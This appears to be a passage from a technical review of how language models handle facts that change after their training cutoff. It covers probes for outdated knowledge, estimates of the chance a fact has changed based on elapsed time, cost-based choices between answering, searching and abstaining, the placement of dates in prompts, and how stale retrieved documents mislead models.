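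If the probes work, the older model should get the higher score. It did in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons across twelve pairs of models. The newer model's probe flagged a question that the older model's probe passed in at most 0.2% of cases. Even for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1, whose assumed cutoffs are only three months apart, the older model scored higher on 99.2% of 128 questions.

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that this excludes every explanation based on the prompt, because the prompts were identical. It does exclude any single rule that gives each prompt one score. But the experiment compares two probes trained on different labels, and the probes would also disagree if each had learned only a threshold near its own model's cutoff.

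The probes for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B could both be right about whether the answer to a question about Pennsylvania's governor in 2024 had changed, without any information about the governor. Llama 2's probe was trained on questions about 2023 to 2026, so 2024 is well within the period in which answers had changed. Gemma's probe was trained only on questions about 2025 and 2026, so if its score rises with the year, it would give 2024 a low score.

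A threshold is a weaker explanation when the question is about 2026, which is after both cutoffs. But the test has another weakness that affects all years. By design, the correct label is always "changed" for the older model and "unchanged" for the newer one, so a probe for the older model would pass if it gave high scores to everything. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to compare the same two probes on facts that changed before both cutoffs, where neither should score high.

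The probes had probably also been trained on some of the facts in these questions. The comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen 2.5 used 985 questions, or 28% of the dataset. Only a fifth of the facts were set aside for testing, and not all of those changed between the two cutoffs. Unless the group trained extra probes for this experiment, many of the questions must concern facts that at least one probe was trained on. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training labels closely.

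#### Assumed cutoffs

The labels depend on cutoff dates that are partly guesses. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the group uses June 2024, while *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, uses October 2024. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) note in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that no exact date is available. For Mistral 7B, the group uses September 2023, the month of the model's release, but as Pęzik and colleagues point out, a release date is only the latest possible cutoff.

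Llama 3.1 8B has a declared cutoff of December 2023, but its average score on LLMLagBench already drops for events from March 2023. Llama and Mistral had probably not learned most of the changes between September and December 2023, so both are likely to have the same outdated answer for a coach who lost his job that October.

A probe that detects outdated knowledge should therefore often give both models high scores, with each model scoring higher about half the time. Instead, Mistral's score was higher 99.2% of the time. The scores seem to follow the assumed cutoffs more closely than what the models had learned, as they would if each probe had learned a year threshold from its labels. This evidence is indirect, because an average can hide many facts that Llama 3.1 did learn, but the paper's controls don't rule out a year threshold.

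### Is the signal separate from uncertainty?

Elbadry and colleagues ran five tests to show that the drift probe isn't just measuring correctness or uncertainty. They compared the angles between the directions, and also the probes' scores on the same questions. The drift scores' correlations with the correctness and uncertainty scores were all between −0.20 and 0.20.

They also removed the other directions from the activations and trained the drift probe again. To remove a direction w of length 1, one subtracts the part of h that points along it:

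h′ = h − (w · h) w

Removing the direction w = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Removing the directions for correctness and uncertainty changed the drift probe's AUROC by at most 0.001, and removing ten directions for one of these properties, one after another, changed it by less than 0.013.

Such tests are easy to pass because activations with thousands of coordinates often contain the same information in many places, so a new probe can recover it after researchers remove a few directions. Correctness and uncertainty are clearly related, and their scores have correlations of −0.13 to −0.40. Yet when the group removed the other two directions and retrained each of the three probes, the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.008.

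The drift probe is probably measuring something other than uncertainty, but these tests can't show whether that is a change in the fact, the year in the question, or the kind of post.

### Steering the model

To test whether the models use this information when they answer, the group changed the activations directly. For questions about heads of government, they computed the average activations for outdated answers and for correct ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. This direction is not the same as the probe's weights.

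The models can answer without this direction, whatever it represents. Removing it changed none of Llama 2's 300 answers and at most 9% of the answers from the three other models in this test.

Adding the direction had a larger effect. The group added a vector about as long as the activations themselves and measured the change in the logits, the scores a model converts into next-token probabilities. Across five models, the logit of the outdated answer fell by 1.7 to 6.5. In Llama 2 it fell by 3.5, which makes a token about 33 times less likely relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. The current holder's logit rose by 0.03 in Llama 2 and by 4.0 in Gemma 2 9B.

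When the model's answer was already correct, adding the same direction lowered the correct holder's logit and raised those of former holders in three of the five models, so this method would not reliably make a model correct itself. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects competition between the names a model has stored for a post, not whether the answer is outdated. That conclusion may be too specific, since a change this large to the activations could weaken almost any leading answer. They tried the opposite direction, which lowered the logits of both the outdated and the current holder, but report no comparison with random directions of the same length.

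### Questions without a year

All the questions in these experiments contain a year, but people usually just ask "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" When a question has no year, the same-prompt argument limits the drift probe as it does a novelty detector. For a model from 2022, the probe's score on that question would have been the same the day before and the day after Shapiro took office.

Retraining the probe on newer labels might change the score, but anyone who has a label for Pennsylvania can look up the state's governor.

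A system could add the current year to every question, which would let the probe's score rise with time. The probe would then forecast how likely an answer is to have changed since the cutoff, which can still help in deciding when to search the web.

Elbadry and colleagues write in their related work section that they tested this use and found that searching when the drift signal is high gives about the same accuracy as searching when uncertainty is high, with fewer searches. They refer to a later section for the results, but that section contains only the comparison of detectors and the experiment with identical prompts. The appendix has no results on searching either, so the benefit remains unproven.

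### When a model learned something

Researchers have also studied whether activations show when a model learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The questions were about 16,000 famous people, but the group replaced each name with an invented one so that the model couldn't rely on its original training.

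The researchers then asked new questions about the invented names and averaged the activations for each of the six sets. Along one direction, the six averages fell in the order in which the model had been trained on the sets. A probe distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. In a version with two sets, they trained the model to report which set a name came from, and it was right about 80% of the time.

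The direction mostly reflects how recently the model last trained on a name. When the group repeated one of the earlier sets at the end, that set's average moved to the "most recent" position. More training on a set also moved its average toward that position. When they continued training on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of the activations did not explain most of the effect.

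The order in which a model learns facts is weak evidence of whether they are still true. Developers usually mix old and new text, so a page from 2016 can come late in training. Even a model trained in strict date order would learn from the same recent pages that Pennsylvania's governor was Tom Wolf and its capital was Harrisburg, and only the governor has changed since. At best, the order could help a model choose the later of two answers it has learned, such as Wolf over his predecessor, Tom Corbett.

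It may not help much even there. In another test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the same names in two sets but asked different questions about them in each. Probes correctly identified which set a question came from only about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. A change of governor resembles this test more than the original one, because Pennsylvania appears throughout a model's training and only one fact about it is new.

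### Other kinds of fact and larger models

The drift probe was trained and tested on the same four kinds of fact. Fierro and colleagues tested their probes for mutable facts on relations that were not in the training data, but Elbadry's group reports no such test. It is unclear whether the probe would work for drug guidelines or sports records without new labels. The labels also require dated records of who held a post, which exist for governors but not for many other things people ask about.

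All six models are small, and no other group seems to have repeated the experiment on these or larger models. The closest evidence from larger models comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who studied outdated documents in the prompt instead of outdated knowledge in the weights. They collected 50 official recommendations that had since been replaced and gave each model the old document with a question dated either before or after the replacement.

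When the prompt contained only the dates, the models' answers changed little. With an added statement of when the document had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. The smaller versions of both models improved less.

The group then examined the activations of the two large models, using up to 20 cases in which each had responded correctly to the dates. They copied the activations at the question's date from the earlier version of the prompt into the later one. This moved the balance between the two answers back towards the old one, by 23.1 logits in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama. Copying the activations at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved it by less than 0.05 logits.

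Large models can therefore represent that something has expired, and use that in their answers, when the prompt gives the boundary. Some of the same components also compared ordinary dates and numbers unrelated to time. A drift probe would pick up this kind of comparison if it had learned a year threshold. A model asked about Pennsylvania's governor has no such boundary in its prompt, and its training text lacks the date Shapiro took office.

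## Using elapsed time to decide when to search or abstain

Novelty, uncertainty and probe scores stay the same when the answer to an undated question changes, because they don't take the date into account. The software that runs a model has a clock, and its operators know roughly when the training text ends, so the software can estimate how long a stored answer has had to go out of date.

### How likely a fact is to have changed

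Let t be the time since the cutoff, and T the average time between changes for facts of a given kind. Suppose that a change is equally likely at any moment, whatever happened before. If t consists of n short steps, the chance of a change in each step is about t/(nT). The chance of no change in any step is (1 − t/(nT))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−t/T) as the steps get shorter. This gives

P(changed) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

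The table applies the formula to three kinds of fact. The values of T are only illustrative.

| Kind of fact | T | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political office | 4 years | 12% | 31% | 53% |
| Coaching post | 1.5 years | 28% | 63% | 86% |
| Capital city | 500 years | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Unlike a novelty score, this estimate rises between the day before a change and the day after it. But it is the same for any two facts of the same kind on the same day. Eighteen months after a September 2022 cutoff, the formula gives 31% for the governors of both Pennsylvania and Texas, although only Pennsylvania had a new one.

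In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) define the staleness of a fact in the same way, as the chance that it has expired given that it was true at the cutoff. They write that staleness can exceed 50% within months in fast-moving fields. Under the formula, that happens within six months only if T is below about nine months. A T that short is plausible for football coaches at some clubs but not for most offices. For their claim, they cite a study by Lazaridou and colleagues that mainly measured how hard later articles were to predict, not how many facts had expired.

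A system should count elapsed time from the model's effective cutoff rather than its declared one. GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell ten months before its declared cutoff. Six months after the declared cutoff, the formula gives a 28% chance that a coaching post has changed hands. Counting from the drop in scores makes the elapsed time 16 months and raises that chance to 59%.

### Terms, elections and answers that change back

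The assumption that change is equally likely at any moment fails for offices with fixed terms. A September 2022 cutoff falls four months before Tom Wolf had to leave office as governor of Pennsylvania. Eighteen months after that cutoff, the chance that the state had a new governor was 100%, not the 31% that the assumption gives. For a model with a June 2024 cutoff, the same 18 months end in December 2025, more than a year before Josh Shapiro's first term was due to end. Only a death, resignation or removal could have changed the answer, so 31% is far too high.

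A better formula treats scheduled and unscheduled changes separately:

P(changed) = 1 − exp(−t/U) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

Here U is the average time between unscheduled departures, and each q is the chance that one scheduled handover since the cutoff brought in someone new. Wolf's term limit makes q equal to 1 for the first model, so the chance of a change is 100%. The second model's period contains no scheduled handover, so if U is 40 years, the chance is about 4%. Election dates and term limits are usually in the training text, so a system can often set up this calculation without any recent news.

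Both formulas also count every change, so they overestimate the risk for facts that often return to an earlier value, as the Emmy for best drama did when it went back to *Succession*.

### Choosing between four actions

Whether a 31% risk justifies a search depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the model certainly had the right answer at its cutoff, and let p be the chance that it has changed since. The four possible actions might have these costs, in invented points:

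- **Answer plainly:** 10 points if the answer is outdated.
- **Answer with a date,** such as "as of September 2022, Tom Wolf": 0.5 points for the extra reading, plus 4 if the answer is outdated, since the date prompts some users to check.
- **Search:** 1 point for the delay and expense, plus 10 if the result is wrong, which happens 5% of the time.
- **Abstain:** 2.5 points.

For the office at 18 months, a plain answer has an expected penalty of 10 × 0.31 = 3.1 points. The expected penalty is 0.5 + 4 × 0.31, or about 1.7, for a dated answer and 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 for a search, so the system should search.

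| Action | Average cost | Office | Coaching post | Capital city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 10p | 3.1 | 6.3 | 0.03 |
| Answer with a date | 0.5 + 4p | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Search | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Abstain | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The model can answer the question about the capital without qualification. If it has no search tool, it does best to name the officeholder with the date of its information and to abstain on the coaching post.

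With these costs, a plain answer is best while p is below about 8%, a dated answer between 8% and 25%, and a search above that. For the office, the system would start adding a date after about four months and start searching after about fourteen. For the coaching post, it would start adding a date after under two months and start searching after about five.

If the loss from an outdated or wrong answer is ten times as large, as it might be for a drug dose, abstaining has the lowest expected loss for a fact with the same 31% risk. By contrast, Mohsin and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best strategy on benchmarks that score it the same as a wrong answer.

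The model may also have been wrong at its cutoff. If r is the chance that it was right, the chance that its answer is still right is r × exp(−t/T), ignoring lucky guesses and answers that change back. With r = 0.8, the risk of a wrong answer about the office rises from 31% to 45%. Uncertainty measures can help estimate r because they often detect guesses, and elapsed time helps estimate the chance that the answer has changed since the cutoff.

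### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, built a system that works much like this. They trained small language models to predict a fact's duration from its wording. The training data were 11,708 facts from TimeQA, with the duration measured from the start of one answer to the start of the next. One version spreads its prediction over 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. The system multiplies the original confidence in an answer by the predicted chance that the fact lasts longer than the time since training:

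adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(duration ≥ t)

The test used 322 questions with answers from both 2018 and 2021, and 48% of the answers changed between those years. The better predictors came within three years of the actual duration for over 60% of facts, but their average error was more than eight years, compared with 10.6 years for always guessing the average duration.

The main test was calibration, or how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two, so lower is better. The table shows this error for T5, an early language model that answers from its weights, and DPR, a system that looks up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

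| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero for every answer that had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Predicting durations cut the error roughly in half. Lowering every confidence score equally, by enough to match the overall reduction in confidence, achieved 63% of that improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR, so much of the benefit came from being less confident in general after three years. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers barely changed, from 0.766 to 0.765 for T5 and from 0.629 to 0.654 for DPR.

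Zhang and Choi also used the predictions to decide when to search. T5 answered first, and if its answer was at least 50% likely to have changed, DPR looked for a new one in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The system searched for 45.7% of the questions. Its accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 17.4% for never searching and 19.6% for always searching. The improvement over always searching is about three questions out of 322, so the clearer gain is the reduction in searches.

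GPT-4, asked the same questions for comparison, abstained on 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. As a yes-or-no detector of changed facts, its abstentions have an AUROC of only 0.58.

Every question in the study had the same three-year gap, so the results don't show whether the predictions would work after six months or ten years. The system also ignores when an answer became true. That does no harm if change is equally likely at any moment, because how long a governor has served then doesn't help predict how long they will remain. But if the office has fixed terms, the start date is some of the most useful information.

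#### Estimates from update records

Later work estimates durations from records of past changes. *HALO* (2025) describes a filter for outdated entries in databases of dated facts. The filter uses the average interval between updates to calculate a fact's half-life, the time at which its estimated validity has fallen to half. Under the formula above, the half-life is T × ln 2, or about 2.8 years for an office with a T of four years.

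Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, tested whether the rate of change is constant. The method fits a Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a new fact has changed by age s is

1 − exp(−(s/τ)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is the simple formula with τ in place of T. When κ is below 1, a fact becomes less likely to change soon the longer it has lasted, and when κ is above 1, it becomes more likely to.

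In data from 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records, κ was below 1 for every group of Wikipedia facts and for every group of medical facts except chemotherapy drugs, one of ten. For example, if τ = 4 years and κ = 0.5, a new answer has a 46% chance of changing within 18 months, compared with 12% for one that has already lasted eight years.

That pattern doesn't prove that individual facts become more stable with age. If a group mixes fast-changing facts, such as a team's coach, with slow-changing ones, such as a country's capital, the fast ones change first. The facts that remain look increasingly stable, even if each fact's rate of change is constant. Either way, an answer's age helps predict whether it will last. Karhade also found that applying a single rate to all facts during retrieval performed 18 times worse than ignoring time.

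### Putting today's date in the prompt

A simpler approach is to give the model today's date and let it work out the rest. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested this with a reform that cut the number of provinces in Vietnam from 63 to 34 on 1 July 2025. They asked 67 models which province various places belong to. Twenty had learned about the reform, meaning they answered at least half of the test questions correctly when the reform was mentioned in the question.

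These 20 models often gave the old answer anyway. When a question had no date, 14 of them gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question helped a lot, and six models then answered every question correctly. Most models that hadn't learned about the reform gave the same answers with or without a date, as expected, since a date doesn't supply the missing fact.

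Where the date appeared also mattered. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers to 80 questions. For GPT-6, putting an "as of" date in the question instead of today's date in the system prompt lowered that rate by 74 percentage points. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never named only the old province.

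Dates also caused some new errors. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 assigned places that the reform hadn't affected to a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on these places by 18 to 21 points. The experiments on where to put the date were unplanned additions, mostly run only once, and concern one event in one country. The questions also mention districts that no longer exist, so some models may have read them as being about the old map.

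The weak effect of the system prompt fits the finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that models can repeat a new year while their verb tenses still reflect the old one. This is a practical problem because developers often put the date in the system prompt. When an answer must be up to date, the system should probably add the date to the question and calculate the elapsed time itself.

A date in the prompt can also affect answers that don't depend on time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tests with no time-dependent questions and changed only the date in the system prompt, using the days of 2024. A model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice tests and up to 14 points on grade-school maths.

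Those figures compare extremes from a whole year, so the usual effect is much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average score, the same as for rewording the system prompt. No date was consistently better than the others. Researchers who compare prompts with and without a date should therefore test several dates, or they may mistake this noise for an awareness of time.

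### How models decide when to search

Pletenev and colleagues found that GPT-4o's decisions to search the web followed mutability much more closely than uncertainty. Searching for mutable facts is sensible, but it leaves out elapsed time. A system that searches for every mutable fact will look up who the governor is the day after its cutoff, when the answer has almost certainly not changed. The study asked each question in only one period, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would search more often as its training text gets older.

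Nobody seems to have tested directly whether putting a date in the prompt makes a model more willing to search. The closest evidence is that models rarely look up the date. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returns today's date, without telling them to use it. With reasoning switched off, five never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time.

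Models can also search too much. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), searching generally improves accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models less likely to abstain on those that don't. A search can therefore turn a correct "I don't know" into a wrong answer, which the earlier table doesn't account for. Unnecessary searching was more common in reasoning models and in systems built for long research tasks, and irrelevant search results made it worse. Results indicating that there was no answer helped models abstain.

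### When searching fails

Searches can give wrong answers far more often than the 5% assumed in the worked example. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced RT-QA, a set of 320 Chinese questions whose answers change daily, weekly or monthly. One is about the average temperature in Beijing over the past three days. The benchmark runs a program that collects the correct answer from an official website at the time of the test, instead of storing a reference answer.

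The best systems answered only about 46% of the questions correctly. The researchers examined over 7,000 attempts and attributed 45% of the errors to problems finding information. In 20% of failures, the system relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening the page.

Another recurring error was taking the date of a search result as the current date. For example, a system would find a page about an event in 2024 and then continue as if it were still 2024. This can happen even if the system has the correct date at the start.

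With a 54% error rate, searching would lose 6.4 points in the worked example, slightly more than answering the coach question without searching. But that rate shouldn't be applied to questions about coaches or governors, which are much easier to look up. GPT-5.4 with search got 86% of a set of fast-changing FreshQA questions right. The RT-QA tests also used older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. A stored answer is useless for yesterday's temperature, so the choice there is between searching and abstaining.

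A search can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. They found questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then gave it one genuine but outdated document. Llama 3.1 switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and Qwen2.5 in 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 also changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document, apparently with the same instruction.

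The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were treating old and new documents too much alike. The test is hard because the model never gets a current document alongside the outdated one. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini current pages, adding outdated ones lowered its score by only about six points. The danger of relying on outdated information is greatest when a search returns only one page or only old pages.

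The elapsed-time formula can also be applied to a page, with t measured from the page's date. For a coaching post with a T of 1.5 years, a page from last week has about a 1% chance of being outdated, and one from two years ago has a 74% chance. If the model's cutoff was only six months ago, its stored answer has a 28% chance of being outdated, so the system should trust the model over the two-year-old page.

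Zhang and Choi tried a version of this by choosing between answers from the 2018 and 2021 copies of Wikipedia. Their system used the newer copy for only 45% of questions, but its accuracy was 19.3%, close to the 19.6% from always using the newer copy. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by both relevance and date. As a result, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The method worked only when the dates were accurate, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top of the ranking.
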